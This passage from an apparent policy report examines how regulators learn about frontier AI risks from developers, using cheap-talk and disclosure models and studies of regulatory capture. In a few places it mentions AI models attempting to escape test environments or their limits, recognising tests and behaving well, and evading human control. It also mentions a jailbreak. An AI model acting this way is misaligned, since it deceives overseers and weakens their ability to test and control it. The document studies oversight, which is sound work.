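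The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, by contrast, has a public list of signatories. Representatives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX met officials on December 3 to discuss carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January. Their controls are supposed to prevent models from reaching computer systems "in unexpected ways", which is closer to loss of control than what a hacking benchmark measures. The accord is a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and relies on what Trump called "self-policing". Because the companies hire the auditors, what the government learns will depend on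 what the audits cover and whether it sees them.

### Studies by contractors

When an agency commissions a study, it writes the question, the contractor finds the evidence, and the contract usually determines who may publish. The study can include views that a company would leave out of a briefing, but the contractor may have no better access to the models than the agency does, and may have interests of its own.

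The State Department commissioned Gladstone AI, a small American firm, to study the national security risks of advanced AI. Gladstone published its report, *Defense in Depth*, in 2024. The report named two main dangers, the use of AI as a weapon and loss of control over it, and recommended legal limits on the computing power that developers may use for training. Gladstone spoke to more than 200 people, including employees of frontier developers, some of whom worried about how their companies made decisions. The report carried a notice that it did not represent the department's views.

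Interviews like these can reveal problems that employees may mention but management would not raise. They are weak evidence of how often a problem occurs, however, and Gladstone had no logs to check people's accounts against. The firm also ran AI briefings for government staff, so it had a commercial interest in officials taking the subject seriously. This interest is no reason to dismiss its findings, but an agency without its own experts would have had trouble telling a well-founded warning from an exaggerated one.

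Scale AI designs tests of AI models, but it built much of its business on preparing training data for the companies that develop them. In February 2025 it announced that the AI Safety Institute had chosen it as the first outside evaluator authorized to assess models. Four months later Meta agreed to buy 49 percent of Scale for more than $14 billion, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead AI work at Meta. The deal gave Scale one developer as its largest shareholder while other developers were its customers. It shows that a contractor's independence can change after an agency has chosen it, and rival developers would have reason to hesitate before giving Scale an unreleased model. It does not show that Scale slanted any test.

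The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon appoint FFRDCs, the non-profit research centers that work mainly for government sponsors, as outside assessors for the NSA's benchmark. Its candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their agreements restrict work for others, so they would not depend on money from the developers they assess, and they already have secure buildings and technical staff. The agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal would add time and cost to a review that lasts at most 30 days, and the centers would still need a developer to hand over the model. But it would allow outside experts who could see the classified evidence to check the NSA's judgments.

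### When the law requires an answer

In all of these channels a developer can decline to hand over evidence, although it may lose goodwill or a contract by doing so. The United States, however, briefly had a legal power to demand information. President Biden's order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the President require information from industry. The order applied to developers training models with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was more than any publicly known model had used at the time. They had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and what their own safety tests had found.

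The order based its reporting requirement on the computing power used in training, which a developer can estimate before a run begins, so the government could in principle hear about a model while it was still being trained. The order also listed evading human control among the abilities that could make a model a serious risk. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not issued a final rule when Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

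The Center for American Progress describes Biden's regulations as small compared with what Trump's administration has built. That is fair about control over releases, but the 2023 order required more information about training than Executive Order 14409 does. Congress could restore that requirement or go further, and the Congressional Research Service cites a bill, H.R. 6356, that would make evaluation before release mandatory for certain models.

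Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 91 it can require a developer to supply documents and information. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 and appoint independent experts to help. A developer that refuses or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents without being asked.

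These powers expose companies to fines for false answers, which briefings and voluntary agreements do not. The Commission still needs staff who know what to ask and can tell when an answer is incomplete. The Act mainly governs models that developers place on the European market, so an internal research model like the one behind the July attack may fall outside it.

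## Why an interested source tells less than it knows

Under the EU AI Act, a developer risks a fine for a false answer. But officials learn much of what they know about frontier models from briefings and voluntary reports, where a developer can be vague or silent without breaking any rule. Economists call the underlying condition information asymmetry, which means that one party knows relevant facts the other cannot observe. It is common in regulation. Tai (2025) points out that agencies get much of their information from firms, which supply test results on new chemicals, for example, and know more than officials about their own manufacturing processes and the cost of a new rule.

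Since the early 1980s, economists have modeled what happens when the better-informed side has a stake in the decision. Their models apply to frontier AI even without corruption or lies, as long as a developer would like an agency to worry somewhat less than the facts warrant and the agency knows this. The outcome depends on whether the agency can check what it hears, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides the earlier theory along this line. If the facts are checkable, the informed side can withhold them but not misstate them. If they are not, it can say anything, which economists call cheap talk. Anthropic's claim that Mythos had found flaws in web browsers was checkable, while a judgment that a model is unlikely to escape its operators' control is much closer to cheap talk.

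### Advice that nobody can check

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies an expert who knows a fact, sends a message about it, and is affected by the listener's decision. In the simplest case, the fact is a number equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose that number is the risk from a new model. The developer knows it, while the agency makes its best estimate from what the developer says and sets the strictness of its oversight to match.

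Suppose the developer wants the agency's estimate of a model's risk to be 0.1 lower than the truth, so it would like a risk of 0.5 to be rated 0.4. It doesn't want a rating of zero, because an agency that badly underestimated the risk might allow a disaster that would hurt the developer too.

The developer cannot convey an exact figure, because no exact figure has a stable meaning. If the agency took the reported figures at face value, a developer with a risk of 0.5 would report 0.4. An agency that understood this would add 0.1 to every report, so the developer would start reporting 0.3, and the agency would have to add more.

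Rougher messages can still be credible. Suppose the developer can say only "low" or "high", and c is the boundary between the two. The agency estimates the middle of the lower band, c/2, if it hears "low", and the middle of the upper band, (1 + c)/2, if it hears "high". The boundary holds only if a developer whose model's risk is exactly c is indifferent between the two messages. That developer's preferred estimate, c − 0.1, must therefore be halfway between the agency's two estimates, at c/2 + 0.25. Solving c − 0.1 = c/2 + 0.25 gives c = 0.7. "Low" then means a risk below 0.7 and leads the agency to estimate 0.35, while "high" leads it to estimate 0.85.

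Neither kind of developer wants to switch messages. If the true risk is 0.75, the developer would like the government to estimate 0.65. It says "high" because that leads to an estimate of 0.85, which is closer to 0.65 than the 0.35 that would follow from "low". If the true risk is 0.65, the developer would like an estimate of 0.55. It says "low" because 0.35 is closer to 0.55 than 0.85 is.

At most two messages can work. A more detailed scale, such as "low", "medium" and "high", would need at least three bands, and the same indifference condition makes each band 0.4 shorter than the band below it. From the top down, three bands would have lengths of x, x + 0.4 and x + 0.8, which add up to more than 1.2 on a scale only 1 long.

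Economists usually measure the remaining uncertainty by the variance, the average squared error of the estimate. An agency that hears nothing estimates 0.5 every time, and its variance is 1/12, or about 0.083. The briefing lowers the variance to (0.7³ + 0.3³)/12, or about 0.031, which removes about 63 percent of the uncertainty. If the developer and the agency wanted the same estimate, an honest report would remove all of it.

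How much the agency learns depends heavily on the gap between what the two sides want. Halving the gap to 0.05 allows three messages, which together remove about 81 percent of the uncertainty. Widening the gap raises the boundary c, which equals 0.5 plus twice the gap. At a gap of 0.25, c reaches 1, so at that gap or any wider one, every developer says "low" and the agency learns nothing.

Crawford and Sobel show that this pattern holds well beyond the simple case, with the expert in effect revealing only which interval the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found errors in the proof that such outcomes exist, but corrected them and confirmed the theorem. These outcomes are also the best available. In another possible outcome, the developer says meaningless things and the agency ignores them, and neither would gain by changing its behavior alone.

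In the example, the agency learns more from a warning than from a reassurance, because "high" covers 0.3 of the scale and "low" covers 0.7. An official who hears that a model is low-risk should still allow for a risk well above the middle of the scale. This depends on the direction of the developer's bias. A company that wanted to impress officials with its model's hacking skill might prefer the estimate to be too high, which would make its claims of great skill the vague ones.

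The agency allows for the developer's interest, so the developer also doesn't mislead it on average. But the agency's estimates are less precise than they would be with exact reports, which hurts the developer too. The developer's loss, measured as the average squared distance between the agency's estimate and the one the developer wants, is about 0.041 with the two-message briefing. It would be 0.01 if the developer could always report exactly. The developer would do better to commit before seeing any results, for instance by giving outside testers access on terms it could not later change.

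### Facts that the agency can check

The theory gives more reason for hope when facts can be checked. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as he likes but cannot lie, because a buyer can open the box later and count.

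If the seller announces "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Every seller with any apples therefore has a reason to disclose them, and in the end all sellers reveal how many they have. In this setting, a rule that forced sellers to disclose would add nothing to a ban on lying, because buyers already assume the worst when a seller is silent.

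Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for persuasion games, and one of its examples is a regulated firm trying to influence a regulator. The regulator does best to adopt "extreme skepticism" and treat anything withheld as unfavorable, and the firm then does best to withhold nothing.

If this worked for frontier AI, agencies would have much less to worry about, because they could infer that a developer that skipped the part of a briefing about escape attempts had something to hide. But Milgrom's result relies on a strong assumption, which he states, that the listener can verify both the individual facts and the claim "I have reported everything I know". Grossman's buyer meets this condition easily because he knows that there is one box and that the seller has counted its contents.

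An agency usually does not know which tests a developer ran. If a developer says nothing about escape attempts, it may have tested for them and got a bad result, never run the test, or run it and found nothing worth mentioning. An agency that assumed the worst from silence would punish developers that were careless or had nothing to report along with those that were hiding something. It would also give developers a reason to announce trivial tests. So a sensible agency does not treat silence as proof of a bad result, and a developer that has one can conceal it by saying nothing.

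Milgrom's model requires a listener to verify that a source has disclosed everything relevant. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could check this by comparing what OpenAI gave them with the agents' message board. An agency in an ordinary briefing has no second record to compare.

Milgrom also considers a listener who can take in only a limited number of facts. The seller then reports the most favorable ones. A listener who knows how many facts exist can partly correct for this. For example, if a developer presents the best five of its 40 test results, the agency can infer that the other 35 are no better than the worst of those five. It can't infer this without knowing how many results there are.

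### What silence is worth

An agency in this position can still learn something from silence. How much depends on how often developers withhold bad results.

The rates in this example are invented. Suppose that 20 percent of new models have some dangerous tendency, such as trying to get around their operators' controls. Developers have a test that sounds an alarm for 70 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. They are supposed to report alarms to the agency and otherwise send nothing.

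Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous and 800 are safe. The test flags 140 of the dangerous models and 80 of the safe ones. If developers report every flag, the agency hears nothing about the remaining 60 dangerous and 720 safe models. A model with no reported flag therefore has a 60 in 780 chance, or 7.7 percent, of being dangerous.

If developers withhold half their alarms, the silent group gains 70 dangerous models and 40 safe ones, so the chance that a model in that group is dangerous becomes 130 out of 890, or 14.6 percent. An agency that wrongly trusted every developer to report would put the chance at about half that. If developers withheld every alarm, silence would leave the agency's estimate at the original 20 percent.

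The agency can then run its own test. Suppose it has the same error rates as the developer's. Among the 890 models about which the developer stayed silent, the test clears 39 of the 130 dangerous ones and 684 of the 760 safe ones, and flags the rest as dangerous.

| What the agency knows | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Silence, and developers report every alarm | 60 | 720 | 7.7% |
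| Silence, and developers withhold half their alarms | 130 | 760 | 14.6% |
| The same silence, then the agency's own test is negative | 39 | 684 | 5.4% |
| The same silence, then the agency's own test is positive | 91 | 76 | about 54% |

With one mediocre test, the agency can lower its estimate below what it would be if every developer had been candid, or it can learn that a silent developer's model is more likely dangerous than safe.

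These figures assume that the agency's mistakes are independent of the developer's, meaning that a dangerous model that passes the developer's test is no more likely than any other dangerous model to pass the agency's. If the agency instead runs an exact copy of the developer's test and gets the same result each time, it catches the 110 models whose alarms developers withheld, but the 60 dangerous models that passed the first test also pass the second. A negative result then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous to 7.7 percent. If developers had been reporting honestly all along, the copy would add no information, whereas an independent test would catch some of the dangerous models that developers missed, and a negative result would lower the chance from 7.7 percent to 2.7 percent.

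The agency's and the developer's tests can also share errors in less obvious ways. The agency may borrow the developer's test software, or use the developer's models to read the logs, as the Hugging Face investigators did. The developer may have trained the model on tasks like those in a published test. The model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave well, which would spoil both results.

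The same arithmetic applies when developers choose to announce good results. Suppose a developer runs its test twice without disclosing this, with independent errors, and announces a clean result if it gets one. A dangerous model now produces at least one clean result 51 percent of the time instead of 30 percent, and the chance that the model is dangerous after such an announcement is 11.4 percent. If the developer runs the test five times, that chance is 17.2 percent, and the agency learns almost nothing from the announcement even though it is true. A registry where developers listed tests before running them would help, even if it contained no results.

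### Complexity and the pull towards industry

In the cheap-talk example, the agency's estimates are vague but right on average, so the example doesn't explain why policy might lean towards industry. The political scientist Nolan McCarty offers an explanation that centers on complexity in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (2013), a book chapter that starts from the debate over bank regulation after the 2007 financial crisis, and in a later article, *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017).

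In the article's model, a legislature decides whether to give an agency power over a firm. Only the firm understands what different policies would do, and the agency can learn only by watching how the firm regulates itself. As the field becomes more complex, the rules move closer to what the firm wants. The firm also puts less effort into regulating itself if the agency's aims differ from its own, because it fears that the agency will take over what it has built and use it against the firm.

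The numbers from the cheap-talk example roughly illustrate why a sensible agency might defer to the developer, although McCarty's own model is different. Suppose the agency can either set the strictness of oversight itself after hearing "low" or "high", or leave the choice to the developer. The developer's safeguards will always be 0.1 too loose, which gives an average squared error of 0.01, compared with 0.031 for the agency's own choices. The agency therefore does better by deferring, even though it knows the developer's safeguards will be too loose.

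At a gap of 0.25, briefings convey no information, but the agency should still defer, because its expected loss is 0.0625 if it defers and 0.083 if it guesses. Guessing becomes better only when the gap exceeds about 0.29. That threshold would be higher in a more complex field, where the range of possible risks is wider. An agency whose own measurements typically came within 0.05 of the truth would have no reason to defer to a developer when the gap was 0.1.

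The policy in this example leans towards the developer in every case, though nobody has bribed, hired or befriended an official. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter conclude from McCarty's chapter that reliance on industry can tilt decisions even when regulators are pursuing the public interest, and that the result may still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. They therefore warn against treating an outcome that favors industry as proof of regulatory capture, a wider notion that covers the industry's own efforts to influence public decisions.

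McCarty's model resembles the White House accord on self-policing, under which companies set up internal controls and hire the auditors while officials watch. It fits the American and British testing offices less well, because they can examine models themselves and so don't have to rely only on a developer's self-regulation. Moss and Carpenter also caution that the problem of complexity can sometimes be overcome. They cite American drug regulation, which itself produces the information needed to do so. Because the agency controls access to the market, it can require a drug company to submit trial results before selling a drug, and so it obtains evidence that it could not have gathered by watching.

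### What rewards candor

These examples all describe a single encounter between an agency and one developer. Grossman says he left out long-term relationships to make the case for concealment as strong as he could. In practice, developers come back with a new model every few months, and an agency that catches one misleading it can discount everything that developer says afterwards.

Reputation can work the same way in ordinary markets. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen 1989) builds on an earlier model in which sellers keep quality high because they expect to profit from future sales. A developer that wants government contracts and quick reviews has a similar reason to be honest with officials. But reputation works only if the truth eventually comes out. A buyer sees the apples on opening the box, but an agency may never learn that a test gave an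 alarming result two years ago. Reputation should therefore do more to keep developers candid about a model's hacking skill, which outsiders can often verify, than about its behavior during training.

Liability makes false statements expensive, which makes cheap talk more like checkable disclosure. Grossman suggests that it can also help when buyers cannot verify quality. A seller can offer a warranty against something buyers can observe, such as a car breaking down, and buyers will be suspicious of a seller who offers less than full cover. A developer could likewise promise to pay for any damage its agents do outside their task. Officials could then infer something about the developer's own view of the risk, at least for damage small enough for the company to pay for. But liability can also reduce what officials learn, because a company that expects lawyers to read its records has a reason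 to keep fewer of them.

Rival developers can supply information that one company leaves out. Grossman notes that in a competitive market good sellers disclose their quality to avoid being lumped in with bad ones, and a developer with strong safeguards has the same incentive. Rivals may also report each other's problems, as Amazon apparently did with the jailbreak of Anthropic's models. They are less useful when their interests align. If none of them wants officials to conclude that the industry's shared training methods are hard to control, five companies may tell officials little more than one would.

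An agency can also strengthen the incentive by starting from a rule further from the one industry wants. *Harnessing Industry Influence* (Tai 2019) finds that industry supplied more information under these conditions in American cases, including rulemaking at the Securities and Exchange Commission and a hazardous-waste law. A "statutory hammer", a strict rule that takes effect automatically unless the agency adopts another in time, can create such a starting point. Companies that want a milder rule then have to provide evidence for it. *Regulatory Capture and Quality*, also by Tai, shows in a separate formal model that the chance to win an agency over can itself lead an industry to produce more information, so completely insulating officials from industry influence might leave them knowing less.

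This seems to conflict with McCarty's prediction that a firm facing an unsympathetic agency will invest less in regulating itself, but both could hold for frontier AI. A strict default, such as no release without evidence about a model's behavior in internal use, would give a developer a reason to hand over the evidence it has. But the developer might do less of the testing that produces such evidence if it expected officials to respond to every result with a new restriction.

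## Capture: interests, culture and information

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain the rules that govern them, and that those rules mainly benefit the industry. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, calls Stigler's article the seminal work on regulatory capture and expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them.

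The argument depends on who has enough at stake to act. Suppose a licensing rule would cost each of 100 million people $1 a year and earn one large company $100 million by keeping out rivals. The company can afford to spend millions on lobbyists, but nobody would spend a day fighting the rule to save a dollar, so officials hear mainly from the company. Dickinson takes this point from the economist Mancur Olson.

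In Stigler's account, established firms want regulation because it keeps out newcomers. An industry can also gain from weak rules or no rules, and *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts both as possible results of capture. A developer could therefore exaggerate the risk of loss of control to get a licensing system that small rivals could not afford, or play the risk down to avoid oversight.

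### What a charge of capture has to prove

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reserve the term "capture" for regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the industry's interests by the industry's intent and action. To meet this demanding standard, a person alleging capture has to define what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry, and show that the industry's deliberate action caused the move. According to *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book in The New Rambler, Carpenter and Moss complain that most people who allege capture make no rigorous attempt to prove this last point.

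Executive Order 14409 illustrates how hard it is to prove capture. Before Trump signed it, the planned review of new models changed from mandatory to voluntary, and the maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30. Both changes go against the public interest if that means giving officials as much time as possible with a dangerous model. But operators of power grids and hospitals also have an interest in getting the model quickly so they can repair their defenses, and they might prefer 30 days.

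The cause is also unclear. Developers had an obvious reason to want a voluntary scheme, but Trump may have had no choice. Just Security argues that he could not lawfully have imposed a mandatory one. To prove capture, the critic would need evidence such as a company's request for the change and a record showing that officials made it because of that request.

This standard excludes cases like the one McCarty models, in which policy leans toward industry without industry pushing for it. An article in ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, argues that a rule's costs can exceed its benefits even when capture did not produce it. The article says courts are badly placed to decide whether capture has occurred, and it welcomes a proposal by Senator Sheldon Whitehouse to have inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, investigate suspected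 capture.

### Capture through interests

Capture through interests occurs when officials favor an industry because they expect to gain if they do or suffer if they don't. The gain may be a campaign donation, a gift or a future job, and the threat may be a lawsuit or bad publicity. This is the easiest form of capture to investigate, because payments and job offers usually leave records, and an investigator can compare their dates with those of official decisions.

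In frontier AI policy, donations matter mainly to elected politicians. Government technical staff are more likely to be tempted by a job, since developers are among the main employers of people with their skills.

A testing office also has an institutional interest in keeping its access to models. CAISSI receives unreleased models under voluntary agreements, so a developer could respond to a harsh evaluation by withholding its next model. A similar worry affected how the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack drafted their report. Fear of losing access can soften an office's findings even if developers do nothing. The result is capture if a developer exploits this fear, for instance by hinting that it will withdraw from the agreement unless the office changes a report.

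### Cultural capture

Cultural capture, also called cognitive capture, works through shared outlook, status and social ties, without bribes or job offers. The legal scholar James Kwak developed the idea in his chapter on banking regulation, *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014). In passages that ProMarket quotes, he argues that financial companies won the cooperation of federal agencies before the crisis partly by convincing them that deregulation was in the public interest.

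Kwak describes three mechanisms of cultural capture. Officials adopt the positions of people they see as belonging to their own group (group identity), people they consider superior to them socially, economically or intellectually (status), and people they know (relationship networks). Wei and colleagues give the example of a regulator who plays golf with trade association executives and gradually comes to share their views.

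Kwak says that cultural capture can operate alongside material interests and is harder to prove. An investigator can look for a payment, but has to infer admiration from behavior. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture also requires intent by the industry, so it would not cover a poor decision that officials might make because they admire a famous engineer whom no company sent to see them.

The status of AI experts can sway officials' views on the risk of losing control of AI in either direction. One expert told Wei and colleagues that executives who oppose regulation praise "the builders", the engineers who supposedly understand AI too well to fear it, and disparage outside experts as out of date. An official impressed by this might dismiss a sound warning, while one in awe of a prize-winning scientist might uncritically accept an alarming forecast.

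### Information capture

Information capture occurs when an industry wins a decision by controlling what an agency knows. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner used the term for cases in which well-resourced companies gain an advantage by submitting more technical material than others can match or an agency can easily process. Wei and colleagues use it more broadly to include information management, which means withholding or selecting facts, and agenda-setting, which means influencing the problems and solutions that officials discuss.

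Information asymmetry becomes capture only when the developer uses its advantage to change a decision, for example by briefing officials on a model's hacking skill but deliberately leaving out the model's attempts to escape a test environment.

A frontier AI developer that wanted to hide something could flood an agency with far more logs than the agency's staff could read, because AI agents produce such long records. Even the Hugging Face investigators, who had asked for more transcripts, left most of the reading to one of OpenAI's models.

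Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for information capture in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the sources that each comment cited. Comments from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues found little evidence that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

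Tran and colleagues' results count against the idea that businesses overwhelm agencies with cited evidence in public comments, but they do not rule out other forms of influence. Trade associations, which typically represent industry, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so some of the industry's evidence may arrive through them. The researchers removed near-identical comments sent by organized campaigns, so they could not test whether such campaigns overwhelmed an agency. Developers also usually share what they know about unreleased models in briefings and tests, which a study of public comments would miss.

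### What experts told Wei and colleagues

Wei and colleagues interviewed experts in January and February 2024 about industry influence on US AI policy. Wei held a fellowship at the research organization RAND. They held 17 interviews, one of them with a group. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former, five with researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

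The interviewer showed the experts a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. The table gives the number of interviews in which experts identified each way as important.

| Channel | How it works | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies influence which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby officials or meet them directly | 13 |
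| Academic capture | Companies influence researchers, who influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold, select or distort facts | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to people they look up to | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence journalists or news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Companies give money or benefits to politicians or their staff | 4 |
| Information overload | Companies send more material than officials can assess | 1 |
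| Procedural obstruction | Companies deliberately delay official processes | 1 |

Each of the other channels, including group identity, relationship networks and the "revolving door" of jobs between government and industry, came up in six interviews or fewer. No expert suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry the way Kwak described in finance.

Experts described some subtle forms of agenda-setting. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue over technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military using statistics that only the military can produce. Officials drawn into these arguments may win a point about a particular test but never get to ask whether the company ran the right tests.

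The counts show which channels these experts noticed and do not measure each channel's influence. The sample was not random, and the prepared list may have reminded people of channels they would not have raised. Cultural capture may also be undercounted because it is hard to see. Most of the experts did not think capture had already happened in American AI policy, though many worried about the industry's strong influence. They mainly feared weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using policy to hold back competitors. These views date from early 2024, before most of the current American arrangements.

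### What senators heard and repeated

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied how industry's ideas might reach legislators. She analyzed six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She classified the witnesses by affiliation, sorted witnesses' and senators' statements into themes, and looked for beliefs that both groups expressed.

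Leach identifies three beliefs: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American AI companies advance American values. She argues that industry witnesses promoted these beliefs and senators adopted them, sometimes without the original caveats. At the first hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI tools might one day help cure cancer, but that current systems could not yet do so. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

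The belief that AI development was inevitable affected what senators thought they could do about loss of control. Blumenthal took the danger seriously and thought that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. But when he discussed the pause in development that some experts wanted, he said, "I don't think it's going to happen."

Leach's evidence shows that senators and industry witnesses shared these beliefs, but it does not prove where senators got them. She quotes both Senator Cory Booker and William Dally of Nvidia using the image of the AI genie being out of the bottle. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker cannot have picked up the image from Dally's testimony. Senator Chris Coons also contrasted Chinese AI with open societies at the first hearing, before the head of a technology company warned against China's approach at the fifth. Senators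 may have absorbed these ideas from industry elsewhere, or the ideas may already have been common in Washington.

The witnesses were also more varied than Leach's account suggests. She writes that industry representatives made up ten of 16 participants, but she lists 21 witnesses in her appendix and classes only eight simply as "Tech Industry". Stuart Russell, an academic computer scientist, made one of the largest claims about benefits, putting the value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more. Leach coded the hearings alone and did not compare them with hearings that had few industry witnesses. Such a comparison, or a record of senators' views before and after they met companies, would be better evidence of whether industry influenced them.

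### Three officials who agree with a developer

Suppose that three officials, Adams, Baker and Clark, each reach a conclusion that suits a large developer.

Adams accepts the developer's estimate that its new model is unlikely to evade control, because it is the best estimate available. This can be reasonable. Reiss (2014) argues that a close relationship with industry can improve an agency's information, and an official who allows for a developer's bias may do better by deferring than by guessing. An investigator should ask whether Adams looked for other estimates, allowed for the developer's interest and would change her mind if an independent test contradicted the estimate, and also why she had no alternative. If the developer kept outside testers away so that nobody could contradict it, Adams's reliance on its estimate could be information capture even though she acted sensibly.

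Baker accepts the same estimate because he admires the executive who presented it. An investigator could check whether he had rejected similar evidence from a less famous researcher. His office could also give officials written claims with the names removed and see whether their judgments changed. A change would show that the speaker's identity mattered. That might be reasonable, since an executive with a record of accurate forecasts deserves more trust than a stranger. Baker's deference is suspect if it exceeds what the speaker's record justifies. It is cultural capture if the company also used his admiration to move policy away from the public interest.

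Clark accepts a warning that advanced models could escape control, and proposes licenses for training them. Large developers benefit because they can afford to comply. They may have invented or exaggerated the danger, but they may also be right about it. An investigator should find out whether people with nothing to gain gave the same warning earlier, and whether the rule targets the danger. A license requirement based on a model's abilities fits the warning better than a flat fee for every company. It would also help to know whether Clark considered a rule that offered the same protection with less harm to small firms, and who drafted the one she chose. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues doubted that such rules would add much of a barrier when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

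Officials' conclusions alone are weak evidence of capture, because companies are often right. For example, if an industry had captured 300 of 1,000 decisions, officials might side with it in 90 percent of those and in 60 percent of the honest ones. The industry would win 270 captured decisions and 420 honest ones, so a decision in its favor would have a 39 percent chance of being captured, compared with 30 percent for decisions overall.

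Now suppose the agency dropped an unfavorable test result soon after a company complained. Assume this happens in 40 percent of the captured decisions that favor industry and 5 percent of the honest ones. Then 108 captured and 21 honest decisions fit, and the chance of capture is 84 percent. These rates are invented, but they show why investigators should look for events that would be rare in an honest agency.

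An agency's own technical staff would help Adams most, because they could produce a second estimate. They would help Baker only if he trusted them as much as he trusts the executive. Wei and colleagues recommend building such expertise, but many of their interviewees thought targeted measures against cultural capture would achieve little.

### Disagreement, official interests and divided developers

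People may call a decision "capture" because they dislike it. The people Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 goals for AI regulation. Someone who cares most about innovation may see capture in a strict rule, while someone who cares most about preventing harm may see it in a weak one. Companies make the accusation too. A LessWrong post, *reverse regulatory capture*, describes the tactic of denouncing capture to defeat regulation. Wei and colleagues also cite research on Boston, where talk of capture helped justify deregulating the ride-for-hire industry. Critics can guard against misusing the term by stating what they think the public interest requires before they know which companies support a decision. They can also say how far policy moved, since Moss and Carpenter treat capture as a matter of degree.

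Some researchers still see widespread capture. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) analyzed news articles published around major AI events in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* and found 27 patterns of "corporate capture", according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. News reports are a good source for the tactics companies use, but they seldom show that a tactic changed a decision.

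Government agencies and other groups have their own interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central government regulator for this reason. It accepts that AI companies could capture a regulator even without corruption, but notes that teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies, all threatened by AI, could also press it to protect their jobs or profits. Dickinson also warns that officials could enforce rules selectively. A national security agency that wants a powerful model for its own work may play down the model's control problems without encouragement from the developer.

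These are good reasons not to assume that a regulator free of industry influence would serve the public. They are weaker reasons to prefer private oversight, because companies can capture private bodies too. Several experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried about auditors and standards bodies, which may depend on the companies they assess. Dickinson would rely mostly on long-established general law, such as the right to sue for harm. This approach works best when victims know who harmed them, but an agent's attempt to escape its limits may leave evidence only in the developer's logs.

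Developers also rarely all want the same thing. Companies that publish their models' weights may oppose rules that their closed rivals accept, and a large company may want its existing practices to become law so that competitors have to match them. These disputes limit what any one company can achieve and offer a way to test for capture. If an official consistently sides with the developer she deals with most, even when independent evidence supports a rival, influence is a likely explanation. The test cannot work when developers all agree, and one of Wei and colleagues' experts called industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence".

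## How sales and rivalry with China shape what officials hear

Developers that disagree about rules also give officials different reasons to worry. A developer may warn that China will overtake the United States if Washington slows American companies down, sell its model to an agency as powerful and dependable, or say that the technology could cause a catastrophe. The same company may make all three arguments at different times. Each one changes how seriously officials take the risk of losing control of AI, though not always in the way the company wants.

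### What each argument does to the perceived danger

An official should hold back a new model for testing if the harm that testing would prevent, on average, exceeds the harm from the delay. In an invented example, a loss of control would do 1,000 units of harm, testing would prevent half of such failures, and the delay would do 5 units of harm. The official should then test the model if she puts the chance of failure above 1 percent, because at 1 percent testing would prevent an average of 5 units of harm.

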